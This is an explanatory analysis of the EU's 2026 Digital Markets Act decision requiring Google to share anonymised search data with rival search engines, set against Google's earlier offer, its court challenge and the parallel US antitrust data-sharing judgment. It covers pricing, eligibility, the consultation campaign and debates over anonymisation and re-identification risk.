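When Google first offered search data to its European rivals, in March 2024, it withheld every query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the previous 13 months. Only one company bought any of the data. In July 2026 the European Commission responded by specifying what Google must share, with whom, how quickly and at what price.

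### The duty in Article 6(11)

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the Commission has designated, if they run a search engine. Google is the only such gatekeeper so far, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026). If a rival search engine asks for Google's "ranking, query, click and view data", Google must provide it on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". The duty covers data on free and paid results, and Google must anonymise any personal data.

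The article sets no price or schedule, and it does not explain how to anonymise a search log. Recital 61, an introductory passage, adds that anonymisation should protect users "without substantially degrading the quality or usefulness of the data", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*. Google was therefore the first to interpret the duty, and it had no commercial reason to make the data useful to its rivals.

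### Google's first dataset

Google opened its European Search Dataset Licensing Program on 6 March 2024, a day before the duty took effect. According to PPC Land's report on the Commission's decision, each row contained a query, a country, sometimes a device type, and one result. It also included the result's average position for the quarter and how often people had typed the query, seen the result and clicked on it. Google provided the addresses of ordinary links, but only the type of block for ads and answer boxes.

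These totals left out much of what a search engine learns from its users. Google's dataset would have recorded one click for each of the two chess pages Desfontaines opened, so a rival could not have known that he left one almost at once and stayed on the other.

The data was also old. Google released it quarterly, three months after each quarter ended, so a search from the middle of a quarter was about 4.5 months old when published.

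Google's main privacy rule was to share only queries entered by at least 30 users. It also withheld the figures for any result that fewer than five signed-in users had seen in the quarter. Together the two rules removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries but only 30 to 40 percent of searches, because popular queries remained. A small search engine had little to learn from these, since even Cliqz nearly matched Google on them.

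The price depended on the buyer's search revenue in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It ranged from €1.50 per thousand distinct queries for companies with revenue below €50 million to €9 for those above €1 billion. A full quarter of data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, which implies about 1.1 billion distinct queries. A company with revenue just under €50 million would have paid about €6.5 million a year, or 13 percent of that revenue.

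Before committing to a licence, a search engine could look at a free sample of 1,000 rows, which contained 58 distinct queries. Between one and ten search engines took the sample. The single licensee bought only a small part of the data.

The Commission treats the low uptake as proof that Google's offer was ineffective. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the test should be whether rivals can get lawful, workable access on fair terms, and that low uptake proves nothing. The objection has some force, since rivals might have stayed away because the data was worth little to them in any form. Google had also excluded AI chatbots, which partly explains the small number of buyers. But the loss of nearly all distinct queries is a defect however many buyers there were. The low uptake is better evidence of how a mandate works when the data holder writes its terms than of the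 value of search data. It cannot be used to separate the effect of the price from that of the missing queries or the delay.

The Commission took more than two years to replace Google's terms. In December 2023, before the programme opened, it told Google that the proposal needed improvement, and it said so again in September 2024. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data so that it could test the anonymisation itself. Google provided access in July, the Commission found inconsistencies, and a corrected dataset arrived in September. Google disputes the Commission's account of these years and argues that no genuine dialogue took place.

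### What Google must now share

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 27 January 2026, which gave it six months to adopt a decision. It set out how Google must comply from now on, but did not accuse Google of breaking the law or impose a fine.

The central rule, which the Commission calls parity, requires Google to share all the search data in the four categories that it collects to improve its own search engine, subject to anonymisation and technical feasibility. Google had previously been willing to license only a few fields that it selected.

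| | Google's offer from 2024 | EU decision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Totals for each quarter | One record per search |
| Distinct queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% under the main rule on rare terms |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location | Country | Regions of about 150,000 to 800,000 people, if enough users are in the group |
| Behaviour | Number of clicks | Order and duration of clicks, returns, hovering, scrolling |
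| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.50–9 per thousand distinct queries | Google's extra costs plus a capped return |

The query data must include what the user typed and any later changes by the user or Google, for example through autocorrect. Google must also share the language, location, device type and the suggestions it displayed. The view data must cover every link and block the user saw, including those under tabs such as "Images", which the earlier dataset left out.

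For clicks, Google must share how long users stayed on a result and whether they came back. It must also provide dwell time, the time a user spent on the results page, or the raw data rivals need to calculate it. For rankings, Google must share each item's position on the page and identify the items around it, instead of giving a three-month average. To protect privacy, Google must group the times into bands and link related queries in groups of at most three.

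The Commission and Google also disagreed about which Google products produce search data. The Commission included image searches through Google Lens and the AI-generated answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also considers the Gemini app a way into Google Search, but postponed deciding how Google should share the app's data. Google won an exclusion for queries from other companies' websites that display its results.

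Google must deliver the data in daily batches, at least seven days after each search. Subject to that minimum, the delay must be as short as it is for Google's own use, if that is technically possible. The Commission's April draft had proposed daily sharing without the seven-day minimum, and Google had objected that nearly immediate sharing was impractical and had no legal basis. The delay hardly matters for searches about chess openings, but when people search for an event that happened that morning, rivals get no Google data on those searches for at least a week.

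### Data on paid results

Ads were among the most disputed items. A rival search engine cannot sell Google's ad space, but it needs to know that an ad was shown to interpret the other clicks. In the "odm" example, a rival that could not see the sponsored hockey link would conclude that most people wanted manufacturers.

Google argued that ads are not part of its search service and that sharing the ads' addresses would reveal which advertisers win which keywords. The Commission replied that Article 6(11) refers to paid search, and that Google had accepted in 2023 that displaying an ad is part of the service on which it appears.

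As a compromise, the final terms require Google to record each ad, its type and position, and what users did with it, but to remove the ad's address as part of the anonymisation. In the "odm" case, a rival would see that 70 percent of users clicked an ad, and could therefore tell that the ordinary links reflect only a minority of clicks. It would not see that the ad was about hockey, so it still would not know what most users wanted. One company had told the Commission that ads from a travel site could reveal that a user wanted to travel. That use largely disappears without the addresses.

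Rivals rated data on paid results 4.4 on average and data on dwell time 4.2, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 means essential. These ratings are weak evidence of value, because the respondents hoped to receive the data and lost nothing by rating it highly. Google complained that some of the Commission's questions were leading, though several respondents gave negative answers. The experiments on Cliqz, Bing and Yahoo cannot confirm the ratings, because they measured the value of more searches and clicks without isolating data on ads or dwell time.

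The Commission also estimated that ads account for about 70 percent of user interactions on the first results page, but its source was a thread on a Google Ads support forum. The argument for including ads does not depend on that figure.

### Which companies qualify

An applicant must run a search engine, which can be part of a broader service such as a chatbot, and must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also either have offered search in the EU for two consecutive years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Google may reject companies under EU sanctions, companies controlled by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks, and companies that would send the data somewhere without equivalent legal protection. Successful applicants must then sign a contract restricting their use of the data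 and pass independent audits.

Google wanted a higher minimum number of users, based on the smallest search engine that had qualified for its choice screens. The European Commission refused because the law reserves choice screens for the "main" providers but grants search data to "any" provider. The threshold of 50,000 users excludes some newcomers. The age rules, as the Commission words them, also exclude some, such as a five-year-old company that launched its search engine last year, which has neither two years of service nor a recent founding date.

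The commentary in Wolters Kluwer objects that the financial test excludes technically excellent companies with little capital. It also questions why Google should assess whether a foreign state controls an applicant, a judgement that public authorities normally make using intelligence and diplomatic channels. The Commission responds to the first point that companies receiving the data may offer better syndicated results to smaller companies, which could help them grow enough to pass the financial test. The smaller companies would then depend on another company's search engine, as most of Google's challengers do now.

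Each recipient can choose how long to receive the data, up to five years from the start of its access. The Commission expects this limit, like the seven-day delay, to encourage recipients to build their own technology. But a search engine needs new records every day because people keep typing new queries, so after five years a recipient would have to replace Google's records with those of its own users. If better results bring in few users, as Allcott and colleagues found for Bing, the recipient could lose much of the improvement in its results. The Commission can revise the limit if it proves too short.

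### Cost or value as the basis for the price

Google argued that fair terms depend on what the data is worth, as they do for patents that an industry standard requires. It compared its dataset with commercial products such as panel data on people's searches and Microsoft's syndicated results. The highest total its methods produced was between $20 billion and $25 billion. Potential buyers replied that the data is a by-product of serving users, which Prüfer and Schottmüller also assume in their model.

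The Commission mostly sided with the buyers. Google may charge for the extra cost of preparing, anonymising, storing and transmitting the data, plus a return on the capital this requires. The return is capped at Google's weighted average cost of capital, the average rate its lenders and shareholders require. Google cannot charge for general overheads, past investments or legal disputes.

Google may add a profit margin, up to that of its own search business, when it charges a company that has had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. It may also add this margin if it shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it. Small and medium-sized companies never pay the margin.

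Companies are not guaranteed a low price, because recipients split the common costs equally. If those costs were €12 million a year, four recipients would pay €3 million each and twelve would pay €1 million each, on top of their individual costs and audits. A small search engine would owe the same share as a large one, whereas Google's 2024 prices rose with revenue. If few companies apply early, each will owe a larger share of the set-up costs, and later applicants will have to match it.

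A cost-based price also gives Google little incentive to grant licences, since it would earn almost nothing from them and would be helping a competitor. A patent holder that earns money from licences wants more licensees, so regulators mainly have to stop it from charging too much. The commentary in Wolters Kluwer argues that Google will be tempted to delay access or make the data less useful, and criticises the Commission for not providing temporary access during disputes over the price. Paragraph 131 of the measures requires Google to grant access within ten days of signing a licence and agreeing the price, so the deadline is of little use to a company still waiting for a price.

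### Copying and expropriation

Google's broadest objection is to the parity rule. It pointed out that Article 6(11), unlike two neighbouring provisions, does not mention parity. It also claimed that the rule would expropriate its intellectual property by letting recipients copy its results, imitate its algorithms and free-ride on its investment. Hirst (2026), in *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political*, reported that other critics also compared the order to expropriation, and that the Trump administration had lobbied hard for Google without success.

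The Commission based its answer mainly on the wording of the law. Article 6(11) lists the kinds of data Google must share and sets no limit other than anonymisation, so partial access has no legal basis. This rebuts the complaint that the Commission invented a duty, but leaves open whether the duty is fair to Google or discourages investment.

The restrictions on recipients help protect Google's incentives to innovate. Recipients may not systematically replicate Google's results, and Google may forbid them to serve results straight from the dataset. The seven-day delay also makes the data a poor substitute for a live search engine. The European Commission concludes that Google will keep all its incentives to innovate, but it offers no measurement to support this prediction. The prediction is plausible because Google will also keep its algorithms and advertising revenue, although "all" is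 probably too strong.

The hardest distinction to enforce is between learning from Google's results and copying them. Recipients are allowed to use the data to train their ranking systems, and the data includes the order in which Google displayed its results. A system trained to predict that order would be close to a copy of Google's. But even one trained only on users' behaviour would pick up some of Google's choices, because users mostly click on results near the top. An auditor could find it difficult to tell the two systems apart from their results alone.

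### The campaign around the consultation

The Commission published a draft on 16 April 2026 and received more than 140 responses by 1 May. In its decision, it describes how Google tried to influence the responses. According to PPC Land, Google contacted more than 60 outside parties, including privacy academics, think tanks, advertisers and publishers. In a one-page graphic sent to at least 15 of them, Google warned that it would have to release data "in the wild" and described the anonymisation as "name scrubbing". The Commission called such material distorted because it left out that only audited companies bound by contracts would receive the data.

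At least 30 of those contacted responded or approached the Commission, and most of them expressed views similar to Google's. Some sent Google their drafts before filing them. At least 18 respondents had financial, professional or membership ties to Google at the time or in the previous two years. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

Google argued in turn that the consultation was neither fair nor objective, and that the Commission relied on "self-interested third parties". This criticism also has some basis, because the companies that wanted the data had a stake in the outcome and the Commission had consulted more than 20 third parties before opening the case. The account of the campaign comes from the Commission, Google's opponent in court, but its main figures come from Google's own written answers.

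Companies often ask allies to respond to public consultations. Paying for responses is more serious, though the Commission gives no figure beyond "several". It assessed each response on its merits and discounted none because of the campaign, so the campaign is little evidence either way on whether the objections were correct. Supporters also asked for changes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre, asked the Commission to clarify which data the order covers, how they would be anonymised and how they would be shared.

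### Deadlines and the court challenge

The Commission required Google to submit an application form and publish a page for applicants by the end of August 2026, and to provide template licences and estimates of its costs by September. Google had to finalise the dataset by November and must finalise the price by January 2027, when sharing is due to begin.

Google updated its programme page on 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe*. Under Google's schedule, applicants could receive the licence agreement from 17 September and samples of the data from 16 November. The samples include 1,000 free rows and, for a fee, up to 10 million artificial queries and 5 percent of the real dataset. Only applicants that have passed an initial audit can buy the 5 percent sample, so they must pay for the audit before testing much real data.

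Google was preparing to fight the order when it published these terms. On the day of the decision, it objected in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that unfamiliar companies would see people's private searches without their knowledge or consent, and that the order put trade secrets and national security at risk. On 29 September it challenged the decision, along with a separate one on its Android phone software, at the General Court in Luxembourg, the EU court that first hears companies' challenges to the Commission (*Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals*, The News International, 2026). Google said the decision would make it share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization", according to a statement quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

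Google had also complained during the Commission's proceedings about gaps in the case file and about the Commission's refusal to share minutes of its meetings with the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators. The Commission replied that 13 of the 56 documents it later added to the file were routine registrations. The court could annul the decision without ruling on parity or privacy if it found that the Commission had denied Google a fair hearing.

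A challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google also asked the court for interim measures. To obtain them, a company must show that it has a serious case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and the court weighs this against the public interest. Google's warning of "irreversible harm", reported in a Euronews headline, addresses the harm requirement. No ruling on the request or the main case had been reported by early December 2026.

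Unless the order is suspended, Google must start sharing data in January 2027, perhaps long before the final judgment. If Google later won, it could stop sharing, but the data's effect on recipients' ranking systems would be hard to undo. A suspension would leave rivals without new data until the case ended, after they had waited almost three years for a usable dataset.

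## Testing the anonymisation of Google's European search data

Google's main public objection to the European order is that it does not anonymise people's searches well enough. The Commission's method keeps most of the rare queries that rivals need and relies on contracts and audits to manage the remaining risk. Google and the Commission both tested versions of the method in spring 2026 and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they used different standards of anonymity.

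### From search log to shared record

Google must turn each day's searches into separate records and deliver them in random order. According to PPC Land's account of the decision, Google first removes whatever ties a record to an account or device, such as usernames, internet addresses and device identifiers. It deletes the exact time of the search but keeps the day. It also deletes results that draw on the user's own account, such as directions to their home, and replaces images used as queries with a placeholder. It shares only the first query of each session in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

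Desfontaines considers this the most important step, because it breaks each person's search history into separate queries mixed in with everyone else's. It would remove the number that linked Thelma Arnold's searches in the AOL logs.

Google must then drop queries that contain a rare name or word. Once a month, it takes 13 months of queries from signed-in users and splits each query into parts. Software looks for names, addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and similar items, and treats each as one part. Each remaining word is a separate part. In the decision's example, "john doe 200 wetstraat brussel 04 12 34 56 78 communications department" is split into a name, an address, a phone number and two words. If more than 50 signed-in users have searched for a part, Google adds it to an approved list for five years. Google shares a query only if all its parts are on the list.

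The anonymisation also removes long queries, because they may contain private text that somebody pasted by accident. For each language, the limit is the length that 95 percent of distinct queries stay below, which for English is between 50 and 75 characters.

Google next checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same combination of language, region and device type. If fewer did, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small it deletes the record. Google also sorts the time people spent on results into five bands, each holding about a fifth of the values.

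Finally, Google links successive queries from the same person if the user clicked a suggestion such as "Did you mean", or typed a new query that contains the whole previous one. A chain has at most three queries. It usually reveals little more than its last query, because that query tends to include the earlier ones.

Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a legal commentary that defends the Commission's approach, gives the example of somebody who searches for "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Suppose that 12 people typed exactly these words in 13 months. Google's old rule requires 30 people, so it removes the query, and rivals never learn which gyms the 12 chose. The new rule keeps the query because all five words are common and it has only 29 characters. Each of the 12 searches gets its own record, with the results and clicks. If one came from a tourist using a tablet, Google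 might have to give the location only as Austria, or delete the record if fewer than 1,000 people in the country searched in English on tablets that day. If the query also included the full name of a little-known trainer, it would fail both rules.

### What each rule removes

The old rule removed between 90 and 100 percent of distinct queries, while the new rule on rare names and words removes between 10 and 20 percent. The published decision gives only ranges to protect business secrets. The 10 to 20 percent range excludes the effect of the other checks. One of these, the length limit, removes about 5 percent of distinct queries by itself, though some of them would be removed anyway.

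The two rules differ so much because 80 to 90 percent of the distinct queries that Google received worldwide over 13 months came from one person each. Any rule that counts people who typed identical text therefore loses most of the long tail, whether it requires 30 people or three. Doubling the Commission's threshold from 50 users to 100 would remove less than 10 percentage points more. Counting names and words instead of whole queries matters far more than the exact threshold.

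As a compromise, Google proposed in May 2026 to use a language model to replace rare queries instead of dropping them. Each would be replaced with the most similar query that had passed the 30-user threshold. Google estimated from a week of Irish data that 20 to 30 percent of distinct queries would keep their original wording. The Commission calculated that the share would fall below 10 percent over 13 months of data from the whole region, because rare queries accumulate.

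The replacement can also change a query's meaning. In one case, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", with a similarity score of 0.97, so a rival would not know that the user wanted a bus. Another proposed threshold would have removed 50 to 60 percent of the web addresses in the results. Rivals need these addresses to decide which pages to crawl.

### Whose identity, and how much risk

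The European Commission reads the Digital Markets Act as protecting the person who types a query, not the people named in it. In the Commission's example, Google must hide the identity of someone who searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, but not Mbappé's name. Whoever receives the data must still follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, when handling that name. Google's earlier method discarded so many queries partly because it tried to remove all personal data from their text.

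Recital 61 supports this reading because it refers to protecting the personal data of end users. The reading also follows draft guidelines that the Commission wrote with the European Data Protection Board. But as Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon point out in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, the same draft states that other people's data should be "at a minimum pseudonymised". That is hard to reconcile with a dataset that contains those people's names. It is also hard in practice to separate searchers from the people they search for, because people look up themselves, their relatives and their neighbours.

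The draft guidelines allow a gatekeeper to combine changes to the data with contracts that reduce the remaining risk. They also tell it to choose the method of anonymisation that keeps the data most useful. The Commission had to decide how much residual risk the changes to the data could leave for the contracts to handle. It adopted a test from its expert report, under which the risk is too high if an attacker could do any of the following:

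- pick a particular person and have a significant chance of finding some of that person's searches with high certainty
- pick a record at random and have a significant chance of identifying, with high certainty, who typed it
- identify a large number of users with high certainty and fairly simple methods.

The test does not define "significant" or "large" numerically. A dataset could pass the part about random records and still expose people. If an attacker could identify the person behind one record in a million, every billion records would expose a thousand searches, and it is unclear whether that would count as a large number of users. Desfontaines accepts that a few records may be identifiable and argues that a formal guarantee such as differential privacy would make the data too poor for this purpose. The experiment by Korolova and colleagues supports his argument, since their noise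 method could publish less than 1 percent of distinct queries.

Google argues that it must make identification practically impossible before it shares the data, so contracts cannot make up for weak anonymisation. It adds that the recipients are search companies with their own records of many of the same people. The commentary in Wolters Kluwer argues in response that the GDPR counts only the means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use. It cites *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's top court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. But a search engine with its own logs has better means of identifying people than most recipients, so the ruling does not settle the matter in the Commission's favour. The answer depends on how far the contracts stop the search engine from using those means.

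Lison and colleagues also argue that only data protection authorities, not the Commission, can apply the GDPR's definitions with the independence that EU law guarantees. They add that the Commission relied on guidelines that it had helped to write and that were still a draft. The European Data Protection Board is separately revising its 2014 general guidance on anonymisation. It opened a consultation on the new version eight days before the Commission adopted the decision and took comments until 30 October 2026, according to PPC Land.

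### Contracts and audits

A recipient must keep the data in a computing environment separate from the rest of its systems, where nobody can combine it with other data or copy it out. It may not pass the data on, and it must delete each record after 13 months. The contract bans any attempt to identify users or to work out which records came from the same person. The recipient must log every access and keep the logs for a year. Before using a model trained on the data, it must check that the model does not reproduce records in a way that could expose somebody.

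Before a company receives any data, an independent auditor must confirm that it has credible plans for its own search engine and suitable safeguards. A second audit within six months tests whether the safeguards work in practice, and further audits follow every year. The Commission can order extra audits. A company that breaks the rules risks losing the data and the money it spent preparing for it.

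Desfontaines names two threats: employees who look up people they know, and product teams that use the data to enrich other datasets. The contracts should work better against product teams, because combining millions of records with customer profiles leaves traces in logs and systems that an auditor can inspect. An employee who recognises a neighbour's search while doing ordinary work leaves no unusual trace. Google argued that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect secret re-identification, and it is probably right about cases like this.

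Contracts also do not bind an outsider who steals the data, so after a theft only the changes that Google made beforehand still protect people. Some respondents wanted recipients to work only inside an environment hosted by Google, which would have left fewer copies to steal. The Commission refused because of its own experience with Google's system. Its experts asked for test data on 11 February 2026 but did not get effective access until 8 April, and in March Google told the Commission that the system had reached its maximum number of accounts. Google replied that it had not built the system for privacy testing, and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty. The refusal denies Google a way to obstruct its rivals, but it creates one more copy of the data for each recipient.

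### Google's claim of re-identification in two hours

Google told a Politico newsletter on 27 April 2026 that its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours, including some with details such as pregnancy. In May, Sergei Vassilvitskii, an expert on differential privacy and a distinguished scientist at Google since 2012, repeated the claim to Reuters, as reported in The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist*. His expertise makes the claim worth taking seriously, but he works for the company that has to share the data.

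Google's team attacked the draft anonymisation rules of 16 April using one week of Irish searches. According to the decision, the whole testing effort lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and so much computing power that managers had to approve it. An attack can run quickly after long preparation, so the attack's short running time is consistent with this but is little guide to how much effort a recipient would need.

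Google also tested the data without the security controls, logging and monitoring that recipients must have. That is a fair way to test what would happen after a theft, but it does not measure the risk from a recipient that follows its contract. The Commission adds that Google chose worst-case queries and did not show that it could find a particular person's searches, or identify people from random records or in large numbers. Google has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check how many of its identifications were correct.

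Google analysed a week of searches from the whole region and found about 2,400 queries that contained both a name and an exact address. The Commission reads this as evidence that such queries are extremely rare, though at that rate they would add up to about 125,000 a year. However, Google counted them before applying the 50-user threshold, which should remove most private addresses because few homes attract searches from more than 50 people. Some of the addresses may also belong to doctors' offices, and many of the names may belong to people other than the searcher.

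According to the decision, none of Google's examples met any part of the residual-risk test. But Desfontaines writes that whenever Google's experiments suggested too high a risk, he and the Commission adapted the measures, for example by using much larger regions and groups. The draft therefore seems to have had weaknesses that the Commission's side took seriously.

### The Commission's linking experiments

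Two outside anonymisation experts carried out the Commission's tests. Desfontaines, whom the Commission was paying, writes that he and a colleague analysed the data and ran adversarial experiments. He had also helped to design the method they were testing. He previously led the anonymisation consulting team at Google, and he is sharply critical of how the company handled the case.

The experts focused on whether an attacker could reconnect queries from the same person, since this would undo the method's most important step. In one experiment, a language model grouped queries that might belong together, concentrating on the most sensitive material. The experts then examined the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible sessions by hand. Many groupings were wrong, and none of the correct ones led directly to a person. Five is a very small sample, even though the experts chose the cases that looked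 most dangerous, and examining hundreds would have been a stronger test.

The other experiment measured how often an attacker would link queries correctly, depending on how similar the queries were and how many others were in the group. For queries on a similar topic in a group of 1,000, the success rate was as low as 10 percent. For unrelated queries, it was close to chance. This matters because Arnold was identified through links between unrelated queries.

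Very similar queries were much easier to link than unrelated ones. The report gave a success rate of 20 percent in a group of 5,000 queries, but Google noticed that this was wrong. The correct rate was about 50 percent, and the 20 percent applied to groups of 50,000. The Commission considers the error clerical and the conclusions still valid. The error does not change the result for unrelated queries, but an attacker who could link half of somebody's searches about the same illness might learn their age, town and treatment from the different wordings.

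In the corrected figures, a tenfold increase in group size also cut the success rate from 50 to 20 percent. Most groups will be far larger than the minimum of 1,000 users. The European Commission states that 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, while Desfontaines gives 25,000, and neither explains the difference. The remaining 5 percent get the weakest protection, and they probably include many people who search in a language that is unusual where they live.

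Google criticised the experts for concentrating on English queries and on searches from the same day. The second criticism is serious because a recipient can hold 13 months of records. If someone searches for the same unusual subject every week, those records offer many more chances to link their searches than a single day's records do.

### The critics and the July changes

Most public criticism was about the April draft. The security researcher Olejnik, in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk*, warned that a hostile intelligence service could set up a small search engine or chatbot to get the data. Josep Pujol, who runs search at Brave, told TechRadar (*Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*) that nobody should share the dataset in that form. His opposition is notable because Brave, a Google rival, could have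 asked for the data, although it already has an independent search engine and might lose ground if weaker rivals caught up.

DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, which want the data, told TechRadar that Google was using privacy as a tactic. Mozilla's head of EU policy argued that competition and privacy can coexist. The Commission then tightened several rules:

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group with the same language, location and device | 50 users | 1,000 users |
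| Location | Map cells of at least 3 km² | Regions of about 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Successive queries that Google may link | No limit | Three |
| Time spent on results | Six fixed bands, the shortest 0–10 seconds | Five bands of roughly equal size |
| Route by which the query reached Google | Shared | Removed |
| List of approved names and words | Updated weekly | Updated monthly |

Another commentary in Wolters Kluwer notes that the separate computing environment was also new in the final text. The minimum number of users and the stricter checks on foreign control make Olejnik's fake search engine harder to set up. The larger regions should mostly resolve his concern that a recipient could watch the searches from one embassy or hospital district.

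Lison and colleagues object mainly to the threshold of 50 users for each name or word, which did not change. The method checks whether each part of a query is common, but not whether the combination is. Olejnik gives the example "cancer treatment for 63 years old female in Brussels", in which every word is common. The query has 52 characters, which may or may not exceed the English limit. Lison and colleagues would release a record only if several people shared the same combination of query and metadata. They point out that the European Medicines Agency accepts a re-identification risk of 0.09 for medical data, which corresponds to groups of 11, and that the Commission never justified its choice of 50.

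The defence in Wolters Kluwer is that a query can be unique simply because language is varied, without revealing who typed it. That is true of the climbing gym example but less clearly true of the Brussels patient example. A rule based on combinations would also have to alter or delete most rare queries, since most distinct queries were typed by only one person. Lison and colleagues would alter rare queries instead of deleting them, but they did not test how useful the altered queries would be. Google's May proposal took this approach and kept little of the original wording, though a method designed by someone with no stake in the outcome might do better.

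Two of Olejnik's attacks still work in principle under the final rules. An attacker could put a private person's name on the approved list for five years by searching for it from just over 50 Google accounts. Google must remove fake traffic from the dataset, which may catch clumsy attempts. If an attempt succeeds, the attacker can read what people search for about that person. People who look up somebody obscure are often relatives, colleagues or neighbours.

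The other attack uses the records of the website that the user visited. If only one person in a region clicked from Google to a particular clinic's page on a given day, anyone with both the search data and the clinic's visitor log could match the two and learn what that person had typed. Placing the user in a group of 1,000 with the same language and device does not prevent this, because the web address singles out the record. A recipient could also match the data against its own search logs. The final rules rely on the contracts to prevent these matches, because removing rarely visited addresses would exclude the pages that rivals most need to discover.

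Lison and colleagues also warned that a person who becomes famous overnight would be missing from the data rivals receive until the next update of the approved list. They were criticising weekly updates, and the final rules allow up to a month between updates. They also objected that Google would choose the software that detects personal data. The Commission now requires publicly available software and quarterly reports on how well it performs and how much data it removes.

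Nobody independent of both Google and the Commission had tested the method before the Commission adopted it. In June, Google proposed 60 days of further development with a privacy panel appointed by the Commission, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission replied that the law gave it six months, with no exceptions. It will review the measures every two years and can reopen the case earlier if outside tests reveal a problem, but it has said it will judge new findings by the principles in its decision, which include the residual-risk test that its own experts wrote.

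## The American judgment against Google: data for approved rivals

The European duty to share search data applies to Google whether or not it has broken the law. In the United States, a judge ordered Google to share data to undo the effects of a proven violation, so the American terms depend on what Google did wrong.

### From the 2024 ruling to the final judgment

The US government and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and a second group led by Colorado followed that December. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine, under contracts that shut out its rivals. About half of all US searches went through these defaults. Google's share of searches grew from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent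 in 2020.

A second trial, in spring 2025, dealt with the remedy. The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop nearly all payments for default positions, offer users a choice of search engines, and share data from its index, its users and its advertising business. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the opinion of 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta (2025) banned exclusive contracts but refused to order the sale, the payment ban or the choice screens. He ordered data sharing and syndication, but in a narrower form than the plaintiffs had proposed.

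The two sides could not agree on how to turn this opinion into an order, so they submitted competing drafts. The judge chose between them clause by clause and entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025. Most of it took effect 60 days later, in early February 2026, and it lasts six years.

### The index and the user data

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) covers two kinds of data. From its web index, Google must provide six items for every page:

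- an identifier, with a note of which other pages are duplicates
- the page's web address
- the time Google first saw the page
- the time Google last crawled it
- a spam score
- a flag for the type of device.

Google must hand over this list within 30 days after a company is approved. The list does not include the pages themselves. A rival would learn the address of the Reddit thread about the grand prix attack and whether Google suspects it is spam, but would have to fetch the thread with its own crawler and decide how to rank it.

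The list should help most with what the industry calls the 80-20 problem. According to witnesses, a company can build an index that answers 80 percent of queries in the short to medium term, but the rest are mostly rare queries that need obscure pages. The list of addresses shows a rival where to find those pages. The plaintiffs wanted regular updates, but the judge ordered a single snapshot, which he thought would be enough to get a rival started. The snapshot will leave out anything published afterwards.

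The other kind is user data from the United States. Google must share the data behind Glue, its log of queries, results and clicks, and the user data behind the ranking model RankEmbed. Google trains RankEmbed on a secret percentage of 70 days of search logs, together with scores that human raters give to results. It must share the logs but not the scores or the model. A small company may still find this sample more useful than the much larger Glue log, because Google has shown that a sample of this size is enough to train a model that handles rare queries well. The company would need its own raters or a substitute.

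Google must provide the user data at least twice during the six years. The court will set the exact number after consulting the plaintiffs and a committee of experts, and any limit must take into account how useful the data remain after anonymisation. Two copies might be enough for stable subjects such as chess openings, because extra data for the same query help less and less, and the first large copy provides most of the benefit. They are much less useful for news, or for queries that first appear after the last release.

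Google may charge only its marginal cost, which the judgment defines as the change in its direct costs from providing the additional data. This leaves some doubt about who pays for preparing the data. Suppose anonymising the data costs $10 million and sending a copy costs $20,000. If "additional" means one more copy, each recipient pays $20,000 and Google pays for the anonymisation. If it also covers preparation, the first recipient could be charged the $10 million as well. The European decision avoids this problem by splitting the common costs equally.

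### What the judge refused

The plaintiffs also asked for the data that Google uses to select, price and place ads. The judge found the request too broad and said the plaintiffs had not shown how it would increase competition in search advertising. The judgment does not specify whether the Glue records must at least show where an ad appeared. If Google can leave this out, American recipients will face the full "odm" problem, which the European rules partly solve.

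The judge also refused access to the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of five billion people, places and things and 500 billion connections between them. He did so because Google builds it from web pages, business listings and other sources, and not directly from records of searches. He excluded data that Google gets from commercial partners for a similar reason, and because rivals can probably buy it themselves. He rejected the request for data used to train Google's Gemini models because he saw little evidence that it gave Google an advantage.

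Syndication is meant to help rivals while they build their own systems. Google must sell them search results and text ads for five years, but in the first year a company may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its US queries, and the limit then falls. The plaintiffs wanted the results sold at marginal cost too. Brave, which sells results from its own index, objected that no independent search engine could match that price and that cheap results would attract companies that only rebrand Google's. The judge agreed and required prices no worse than those Google offers its other customers.

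### How a company qualifies

To become a qualified competitor, a company must offer, or plan to offer, a general search engine, search text ads or an AI product that answers questions on a wide range of topics in the United States. It must also:

- meet data security standards
- accept regular security and privacy audits
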